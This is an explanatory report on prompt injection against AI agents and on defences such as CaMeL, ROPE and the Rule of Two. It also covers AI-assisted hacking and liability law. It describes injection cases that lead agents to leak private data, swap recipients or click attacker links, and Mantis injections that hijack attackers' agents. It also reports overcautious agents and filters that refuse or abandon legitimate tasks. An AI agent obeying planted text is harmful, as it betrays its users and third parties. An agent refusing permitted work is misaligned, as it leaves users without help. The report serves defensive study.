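Simple code can be more dependable when it has something definite to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences on models that held secrets, using an attacker that kept adapting. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works for a known password but not for questions that need judgment, such as whether a refund is fair.

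### Agents that are safe because they stop working

Refusing is the right response to a jailbreak, but in an indirect injection the information the user needs is often in the same document as the attack.

Discarding that information can make an agent less useful. When He and colleagues put the Prompt Guard filter in front of Qwen3-4B, injections that imitated speaker markers succeeded in 0.2% of runs. But the filter discarded each flagged document whole, and the agent completed 16% of its users' tasks, compared with 32% when it had no protection. Training can also reduce the share of tasks a model completes. After Llama-3.1-8B learned by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks, the share it completed with no attacker present fell from 40% to 15%.

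Retraining a filter on the latest attacks carries this risk too. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a filter for two web agents that attackers had compromised in about nine runs out of ten. The attack success rate fell to zero for both. False alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other, so the filter had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

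Developers can discourage agents from giving up after they refuse an attack by also rewarding progress on the user's task. CoDeL's scoring gives an agent 2 points for a step that refuses the attack and 1.2 for one that advances the task. It deducts 2.5 points for a wasted step and 8 for a successful attack. An agent that refuses the injection and keeps working therefore gets 3.2 points for that step, while one that refuses and gives up loses half a point.

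Testers also need to consider attack success and task completion together. Adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-27B with a training defence called SecOPD succeeded in 12 of 40 tasks, yet the agent completed the user's request in 37. So in at least nine tasks, it did what both the user and the attacker wanted. A better score would count only the runs in which the agent finished the user's task and did nothing for the attacker.

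## Can a system be built so that a fooled model does little harm?

Training and filters reduce the number of injections that work, but an assistant that reads thousands of emails may still read one that does. Developers can plan for this because the software around the model controls whether each tool call runs. If that software follows fixed rules, no wording in an email can make it break them. OpenAI advises companies that their controls on agents "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

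The simplest way to limit the harm a fooled model can do is to take away one of its permissions. The strictest is to rebuild the agent around a plan that nothing it reads can change. Stricter designs give firmer assurances, but their agents usually complete fewer tasks.

### Fewer permissions and isolated execution

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that only summarises mail, for example, doesn't need permission to send any.

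Permissions are harder to set for a coding agent, because nobody can list in advance every command it will need. Developers can instead limit where the commands run. According to Sophos, the agent OpenClaw can run its tool calls in containers, closed-off environments that limit access to the rest of the computer. Users have to turn this on, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that it is "not a perfect security boundary". A tool called nono has the operating system block access to sensitive files and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory. The model can't override either restriction.

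Isolation protects an email assistant less, because its useful action, sending email, is also the harmful one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injection can still leak private data in a plausible message.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gave developers a simple test, based partly on the lethal trifecta. It lists three properties an agent can have:

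- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule covers more than data theft, because deleting an inbox counts as changing something.

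Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or it could work in a test environment that contains no real data. It could also read everything but send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The last option keeps most of what people want from an assistant. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session, for example by researching a question on the open web and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files.

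The rule can limit harm even when the model is fooled, but only if the developer knows what the agent can reach. A developer could easily have decided that Cline's issue-reading agent had no sensitive access, because its route to the publishing keys went through a shared cache.

Meta also acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give false answers, and that some popular uses don't fit it. For instance, an agent that works in the background while its owner sleeps has nobody to ask.

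### Two models, only one of which reads the email

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

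If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a placeholder name and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize whatever the placeholder contains. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it under a second name, and the privileged model sends a command to display it. An injection in the email can corrupt the summary but can't trigger a tool call.

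The quarantined model can send an answer directly to the privileged model only if software can verify that the answer contains no instructions, for example by checking that it is one of five permitted categories. *SPA* (2026), a later system of this kind, requires every reply from the quarantined model to fit a preset format.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse. Researchers at Google DeepMind later also pointed out a security flaw. Suppose the privileged model has to send Bob a document and uses the quarantined model to find his email address in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the address in the placeholder without detecting that it is wrong.

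### CaMeL, step by step

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to fix this flaw. It keeps the two models and adds a plan written as a program, labels that record where each value came from, and a policy check before each tool call. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design and calls it the first credible mitigation he has seen that doesn't just add more AI.

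Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last email." The privileged model receives this sentence and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes the whole plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python before anything opens the mailbox. Special software then runs the plan and labels every value. A simplified run might look like this:

| Step in the plan | Value | Label |
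|---|---|---|
| Get Bob's last email | The text of the email | Untrusted |
| Ask the quarantined model which document Bob wants | "Spring budget" | Untrusted, because it came from the email |
| Fetch that document from the user's files | The budget | Private, and chosen using untrusted text |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | An email address | Untrusted, because it came from the email |
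| Send the document to the address | None yet | The software checks the policy first |

The policy for sending email might require that the user trusts the recipient and that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. If the address matches Bob's entry in the user's contacts and Bob is allowed to read the budget, the software sends the email without asking. If the address is unfamiliar, the software can ask the user or refuse.

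Suppose Bob's email quotes a message from a customer who has hidden an injection in it. If the injection is an instruction to send the tax documents to an outside address as well, the system doesn't send the extra copy, because the plan contains only one step that sends anything. If the injection replaces Bob's address with the customer's, the policy check catches the unfamiliar recipient.

The injection could also change the name of the document to "tax return", and the plan would then fetch the tax return. A policy that lets Bob read only shared work files would prevent it from being sent to him, but one that lets the user's contacts receive any file would allow it. The user's private document would then have gone to the wrong person, although the customer would gain nothing unless he could also read Bob's mail.

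### What CaMeL guarantees and what it leaves open

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's main guarantee is that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted text may influence which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL also guarantees that every tool call meets the developer's policy, but this guarantee is only as good as the policy and adds no protection if the policy allows everything.

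The text the user sees can still be false. If the user asks for a summary of a CV, the plan can run as written and display a summary that the applicant dictated. No tool call breaks a rule, so the software has nothing to block.

An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for what might appear, such as a step to close a cookie notice if there is one. In one of the paper's attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The quarantined model reported the position of the fake notice, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Policies help little here because the position of a click doesn't show what the click will do.

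CaMeL's guarantee depends on no attacker having tampered with the information it treats as trusted. The planner reads tool descriptions, so a poisoned description like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration would probably reach the model that CaMeL is supposed to protect.

The labels can also miss a leak. In CaMeL, a value becomes secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that skipping such a step can also reveal the secret, yet the unchanged value keeps its public label. An attacker who can't write the plan could exploit this only if the planner included such a step, so it looks like a smaller risk than a careless policy. Garby and colleagues also built an agent on rules that a proof checker had verified, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's simulated bank.

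A more practical weakness appears when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the first to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. It got the applications from a database agent, put the summary into a written instruction, and passed this to a notification agent. The instruction now contained an injection from the database, and the notification agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request. Its planner therefore added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

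The researchers' fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and software refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. Without protection, the models differed widely. GPT-4.1 followed 36.1% of the injections, whereas GPT-5.5 followed none in 949 runs. The attacks were chosen in advance, so GPT-5.5 might do worse against an attacker who adapts. A company using GPT-5.5 would therefore be adopting CaMeL for protection from attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain.

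### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". In later tests by other researchers, very few attacks got through, but the agents completed considerably fewer tasks.

CaMeL's fixed plan and its policies each reduce the number of tasks it completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the plan's effect by switching the policies off. On a benchmark of industrial office work, CaMeL still reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies about 27 points for the other three. Garby and colleagues measured the policies' effect in AgentDojo's simulated bank, where turning them on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. A company that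 wants the guarantees of both the plan and the policies would therefore probably lose more than 13.4 points, even with the strongest models.

Plans fail partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before the tool runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. A company with 20 tools of its own can write these descriptions once, but that is harder for a user who connects whatever tools they find.

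The restriction hampers agents more when they operate a screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. Even so, their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

### ROPE: checking where a value came from

CaMeL fixes an agent's steps in advance. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) lets the agent choose its steps as it goes but restricts where sensitive values may come from.

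Before anyone uses the agent, its developers list every tool that changes something and every input that an attacker could misuse, such as the recipient of a payment. They give each of these inputs a default rule. When a request arrives, a separate model reads it and trusted facts about the user's account, then adjusts the rules to fit. As the agent works, software records who supplied each piece of text, using evidence a sender can't forge, such as the verified address on an email. Ordinary code then checks each sensitive value before a tool call runs.

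In one test, the user said that Lily had emailed a link to a document and asked the agent to download it, summarise it and send her the summary. The request didn't include Lily's address, but ROPE accepted both the address and the link because they came from Lily, whom the user had named as a source. A stranger could claim to be Lily in an email, but the email would carry the stranger's own address.

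ROPE guarantees that an input whose rule names a trusted source never receives a value that appears only in text an attacker could have written. The guarantee holds if the platform's records of who wrote what are correct, the developers' list is complete, and attackers can't alter the user's own records. Rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker, because the code doesn't evaluate what the text says. But the agent can still choose the wrong value from a trusted source, and the rule can't cover free text such as the body of a message.

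Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require an agent to change its plan. Without a defence, between 37% and 62% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With ROPE, at most 0.3% succeeded, and attacks optimised against the defence did little better.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with ROPE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 36.7% |
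| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of these models. This shows how badly a fixed plan can do on changing tasks, but the test is harsh on CaMeL because all four models are old, and stronger models seem to lose less performance with CaMeL. Three of ROPE's five authors also helped create AgentDyn, so a test by another group would be useful.

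ROPE's failures show the limits of checking sources. On three parts of AgentDojo, an average of 3.7% to 4.6% of attacks still succeeded. In one successful attack, the user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. An injection in the article made the agent send Alice a phishing link too, and ROPE allowed the message because the user had chosen the recipient. In other cases, the agent recommended a hotel that an injection had promoted, without making any harmful tool call.

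ROPE can also refuse a legitimate action for the same reason it refuses a harmful one. When a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, ROPE blocked the payment because the company's account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have written their own. Similar refusals accounted for 83 of the 96 failed ordinary tasks in which ROPE had blocked something. The user could avoid the problem by typing in the account number, but that is some of the work they wanted the agent to do.

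The defense also needs a capable model to adjust the rules. When Gemini 3 Flash did this instead of Claude Opus 4.8, it relaxed too many rules, so attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time. Not allowing any rules to be relaxed stopped the attacks, but agents that used cheaper models for the rules then completed at most 18% of tasks.

### Asking the user

Most of these designs ask the user to decide when the software can't. Willison argued in 2023 that people would soon learn to click "OK" to everything, because they use an assistant to avoid tedious work. The CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue as a limitation. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. That incident is a good reason not to rely on constant vigilance, but it doesn't show how often people approve harmful requests.

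A careful user can also approve something harmful because the request doesn't show what will happen. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user had to scroll sideways to see that the message contained their chat history. A request that named the file and showed that the user had never written to the recipient would be much easier to judge than a bare request for permission to send a message.

Even an accurate request doesn't protect the user if the agent can change the action after the user approves it. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by tying each approval to the exact action. If the agent proposes to email an invoice, trusted software records the recipient, channel, invoice version and session, and computes a code from them. A separate program, the only one that can send email, recomputes the code before sending. If the agent has changed the recipient,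 the codes don't match and the program refuses. Each approval also expires and works only once.

SecureClaw also keeps private data away from the agent, which works with short summaries and reference numbers instead. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70% to 61%. SecureClaw cannot verify that an approved action is what the user wanted.

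Another way to reduce fatigue is to ask early. In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), software turns the user's request into rules about which commands, files and websites the agent may use. The user confirms the rules before the agent calls any tool, so no injection from a web page or email can have influenced them. After that, the software interrupts only when a tool call is unclear. In tests with instructions hidden in downloaded skills, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 57% to 87%, so about one in eight still got through.

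Some decisions remain difficult even for an attentive user. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to investigate a bug report. The report contains a command that supposedly reproduces the bug but actually installs malware. Developers make this mistake without AI, and one who would have run the command themselves would probably let the agent run it.

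### Layers in products

Each of these safeguards leaves a gap, so companies combine several. OpenAI retrains the agent in Atlas on attacks that still work, monitors it and advises users to make narrow requests. It also advises companies that use agents to keep auditable records of what an agent did and to consider where the agent runs and what it can reach before deploying it. Meta recommends its Rule of Two alongside filters for injections and checks on the code that agents write.

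Layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. If a filter and a limit on recipients each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 100 gets past both. But a filter and a trained model may both miss the same unfamiliar wording, in which case the second adds little. A limit on recipients doesn't depend on wording. Microsoft's Copilot had several layers, and EchoLeak succeeded because its finders discovered a separate gap in each one.

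### Should the plan be allowed to change?

The main disagreement about strict designs is whether they suit agents that have to respond to what they find. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argued in March 2026 that fixed plans are too brittle for general-purpose agents. If an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address, a useful agent would read the documentation and try the new address, while one with a fixed plan might repeat the failed request. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each error message determines what to do next. A planner can prepare branches for a few likely problems, but not for every error a program might produce.

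Xiang and colleagues make a similar argument about fixed policies. A rule that the user must name the recipient of every payment would block a user's request to pay an emailed bill. But it wouldn't help if the user asked the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and an injection on the shop's website inflated the price.

Zhao and colleagues likewise call CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues are more optimistic, because CaMeL caused the fewest additional task failures in the strongest models. However, they tested only five models, and the trend was less regular on their second benchmark. Better models will probably write better plans, but no model can base a plan on an error message that doesn't exist yet. Progress should therefore reduce failures caused by badly written plans more than failures on tasks like debugging.

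The benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn can't show how often an agent needs to change its plan or policy in real use, because neither is a sample of what people ask their agents to do. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change, so it favors fixed plans, while AgentDyn's tasks often require one by design.

Letting the plan change gives up the guarantee that made CaMeL attractive, and Xiang and colleagues accept this. They propose that a model judge each change from a structured description alone, without seeing the raw text of any web page or email. They aim to stop easy attacks and make the rest difficult, much as an employer accepts that a human assistant might occasionally fall for a scam. Willison's objection that 99% is a failing grade in security applies here too. Their paper doesn't test the proposal, and a structured description can still contain something the attacker chose,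 such as the name of a malicious package.

Both sides are right about different tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who recommend designs that prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". That limit is reasonable for an agent that pays invoices, because the steps hardly vary and a mistake is expensive. A debugging agent needs to be free to change its plan, but it can often work in a sandbox without passwords or customer data, and a person can review its code before anyone uses it.

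An email assistant gets some requests whose steps a planner can write in advance, such as "Send Bob the document he asked for," and others where it can't, such as "deal with my inbox." A developer could run the first request under CaMeL. For the second, the developer could let the assistant read and draft freely but require approval before it sends anything.

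## What limits attackers' use of AI, and what do the rules require?

Designs like CaMeL and ROPE protect an agent's owner, but they can't stop an attacker who runs their own agent. Any limits on that agent have to come from the model's developer or from the law. A developer has four main controls, most of which depend on keeping the model on its own servers.

| Control | While the developer runs the model | Once the weights are public |
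|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops openly harmful requests, though a false story often gets past it | Anyone with the skill can train it away |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can connect suspicious requests and cut off the customer | No effect, because the developer sees no requests |
| Identity checks and restricted release | Only vetted customers get the strongest hacking abilities | No effect on that model |
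| Removing attack material from training | Makes the model less skilled for everyone | Still works, unless someone trains the skill back in |

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists three defenses for Gemini: protections inside the model, classifiers, and disabling malicious accounts. Monitoring can catch attacks that refusals miss. An attacker can split a break-in into small requests that each look like routine programming, and only someone who sees the account's whole history can tell what they add up to. But a banned customer can come back under another name or buy access from a reseller.

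Identity checks make that harder. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals use its models for more sensitive work once they prove who they are. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that the company can monitor and block dangerous requests, as Martin (2026) explains in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. It sells the same underlying model to everyone else as Fable, with extra safeguards.

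Restricting access to one company's model helps only until somebody publishes an equally good one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) treats this gap as advance notice of when an ability will become available without a closed developer's protections. Restricted release therefore gives defenders a few months to find and fix flaws first.

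### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the attack material

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Before publishing the weights, it tried to make the model worse at hacking and measured the result. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account.

Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws as its training continued, and traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose.

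Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, and a version trained with the attack material left in solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the attack material reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57.5 to 48 percentage points, or by about a sixth.

The difference matters even less to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the released model would succeed in about 43% of them, and it would score higher with five attempts than the untrimmed version did with three. Real attempts aren't independent, but more attempts could still make up for some of the lost skill.

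Most of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, since Moonshot left that in. If so, developers can't remove much more of the skill without making the model worse at writing code. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers have done, but it is evidence that this control is weak.

UK AISI tested the released Kimi K3.1 Pro in December on simulated company networks. On three of them, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't need to jailbreak it. Martin reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

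Its predecessor, Kimi K3, hadn't refused either. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation of the model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations. But K3 was much less capable than the leading American models, completing an average of 17 steps on a simulated network compared with their 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies judged that it could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

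Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it doesn't extend what attackers can already do. Mythos 5 was four months old when K3.1 Pro came out, but it was not public in the same sense, because Anthropic chose who could use it. The UK's tests suggest that K3.1 Pro gives everyone roughly the capabilities that Anthropic was limiting to vetted customers.

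### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The same access can help attackers, which is known as the dual-use problem. For example, an administrator and a criminal might ask a model, in identical words, to explain how a newly patched flaw works and write a program that triggers it, and the best answer to both can be the same. The administrator might use it to find out which of the company's servers are vulnerable, and the criminal to break into them.

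A strict refusal at first stops both the criminal and the honest administrator. The criminal can then lie or download a model that doesn't refuse, while the administrator may give up. Refusals can therefore hinder defenders more than experienced attackers. They probably do more good against beginners who don't know what else to try.

There is good evidence that AI helps defenders. Anthropic and Mozilla reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla fixed most of the 22 in its next release. Anthropic also asked the model to exploit the flaws. After several hundred attempts costing about $4,000, the model had succeeded with two, and only in a test version without some of the browser's protections. At the time, models seemed to be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favours defenders who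 can publish a fix. Google's Big Sleep also looks for flaws, and its CodeMender repairs them.

That advantage may not have lasted. Seven months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on exploiting flaws with protections switched on. The two tests used different software, and Moonshot's agent got a hint, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be risky to rely on models being bad at writing exploits.

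Attackers can also use patches to find the flaws they fix, and defenders have less and less time to install them. In late August 2026, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and they probably also used language models to build their exploits. At one organisation, the intruder had full control of the network within minutes.

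An organisation that installs updates 30 days after their release would have been exposed to that campaign for 26 days. It would, however, have installed the patch for the WannaCry worm before the worm struck in 2017, 59 days after the patch was released.

The Firefox and PaperCut cases differ mainly in how fixes reach users. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so once Mozilla fixes a flaw, it soon stops being useful to attackers. PaperCut runs on servers that thousands of organisations maintain themselves. AI is likely to help defenders most where one company can update every copy, and attackers most where each customer has to install the fix.

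### Injecting the attacker's agent

An attacker's AI agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, like any other agent, because it has to read what its target sends back, such as web pages, error messages and files, and the target can put instructions there. Website owners already use simple injections against scrapers. Defenders have more to gain from using them against hacking agents, but also more to worry about.

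Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese tested the idea with a system called Mantis, described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). Mantis sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent connects to one, the reply contains an injection hidden from any person watching the screen. In the passive version, the injection sends the agent to explore an endless supply of fake files, which wastes the attacker's time and money. In the active version, it gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. The defence worked more than 95% of the time against models from 2024.

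*LLM Agent Honeypot*, a later paper by Reworr and Volkov, applied the idea more cautiously, using injections only to identify AI agents. Their decoy server gave visitors instructions that a language model would follow but an ordinary script wouldn't. It also timed the responses to distinguish agents from people, who type more slowly. In about three months, the server recorded more than eight million break-in attempts, only eight of which appeared to come from AI agents. This was before the campaigns of 2026, so the share is probably higher now.

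Defenders' agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning showed in *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (2025) that a malicious web server could take over an agent that security professionals use to test websites. They then added several layers of protection to the agent. Attackers can protect their own agents the same way, especially since many use the same free frameworks.

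Every improvement that helps an email assistant ignore planted instructions also helps a criminal's agent built on the same model resist defensive injection. But an attacker who moves to an open-weight model to avoid monitoring may lose some of this protection. In PromptArmor's office tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was much easier to hijack than GPT-6 Astra. If that difference carries over to hacking, which is uncertain, defensive injection may work best against the models that developers control least.

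The risk to innocent agents depends on where the defender puts the injection. A search engine's crawler or a customer's assistant might read it on a public page. Putting it in a decoy is safer because legitimate visitors have no reason to go there, though a company's own testing agent might still visit.

Taking over the computer an attack comes from is much riskier, because it may not belong to the attacker. The agents that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours ran inside a victim's cloud account. A defender who took over the computers running them would have broken into another victim's systems.

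Using prompt injection to hack back at an attacker may be a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to other people's computers and has no exception for self-defence. Bills to allow limited hacking back, introduced in 2017 and 2019, did not pass. A defender could argue that they only displayed some text and that the attacker's own agent ran the command. That argument is weak if the defender wrote the text for that purpose, and few companies would want to be the first to test it in court. Wasting an intruder's time is much easier to defend legally.

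### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two sets of security requirements that are relevant to hijacked agents. The first applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use. These systems must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses to change how they behave. The Act mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but does not name prompt injection.

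Software that scores CVs is high-risk, so its provider would have to protect it against instructions hidden in an applicant's CV, and the recruiter would have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the software. An ordinary email assistant isn't on the high-risk list. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

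The second set applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models with adversarial attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The duties apply even if a developer publishes its model's weights.

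In both cases a regulator can fine the company, but none of the money goes to the victim. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims claim compensation, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with agents, some during testing.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. A person can claim from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence, and the maker can't reduce its liability just because a hacker contributed to the damage. But the directive covers only some kinds of damage. Someone might have a claim if a hijacked assistant destroyed their family photos, but probably not if it sent their tax documents to a stranger, because the directive doesn't treat a breach of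 privacy as damage in itself.

Under data protection law, a company whose assistant leaks its customers' personal data may be liable to those customers if its security was inadequate, whoever made the model.

### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that developers assume prompt injections will succeed when a model reads untrusted sources, and design the rest of the system accordingly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications. It doubts that any foolproof prevention exists, and recommends minimal permissions, human approval for risky actions and regular adversarial testing. The first risk on its December 2025 list for AI agents is attackers redirecting an agent's goals.

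The advice is sound and consistent with most of the evidence on system design, but it is voluntary, so no one is accountable to NIST or OWASP for a hijacked agent. It could still matter in court, where a company that gave an agent every permission and let it act without approval would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care, because two well-known bodies had advised against doing this.

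### The SAFE AI Act draft

No US federal law specifically assigns liability for what an AI agent does, although Congress has several proposals. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers, the companies that put a system to use. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

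Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft by early December. The bill goes further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, putting government evaluators inside AI companies, and letting the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Jacobs also promises civil penalties and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

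The draft isn't law, and it has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect until mid-2028.

The liability rule fits the Hugging Face breach well, because nobody had told OpenAI's agent to attack another company. The EU's product rules probably wouldn't cover it, because the model wasn't yet on the market and the victim was a company rather than a person.

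The rule fits a hijacked agent less well. If an injection makes an email assistant send phishing links to its user's contacts, the contacts are third parties, and the developer didn't intend the action. But the attacker did intend it, and the developer could argue that the attacker caused the harm. If the assistant forwards the user's own tax documents, the victim is the developer's customer, who may not count as a third party. The user would then have to rely on ordinary contract or negligence law, and the terms of service often limit those claims.

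### Where no rule gives an answer

The hardest cases involve several companies. In the attack on Cline, Anthropic made the model, Cline let it run commands while reading text from strangers, and the attacker could reach the publishing keys through GitHub's shared cache. Making the model's developer pay would encourage more resistant models, but Cline could have prevented the attack by changing a few settings. None of these rules makes clear how to divide the loss. The attacker ought to pay for all of it but is usually impossible to find.

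If a criminal downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and uses it to hack a hospital, the model is doing what its user intended, so a rule about unintended actions may not apply. Even if the rule did apply, an American court might struggle to make the model's developer in Beijing pay.

It is also unclear whether US banks must refund a payment that an AI agent was tricked into making. Banks generally have to refund a consumer for an unauthorised electronic transfer, but not for one made by a person the consumer had given access to the account. The rule predates AI agents. If someone lets an agent use their account and a web page tricks it into sending $5,000 to a stranger, the bank could argue that the customer had given the agent access. The customer could argue that an agent isn't a person and that they never agreed to the payment.
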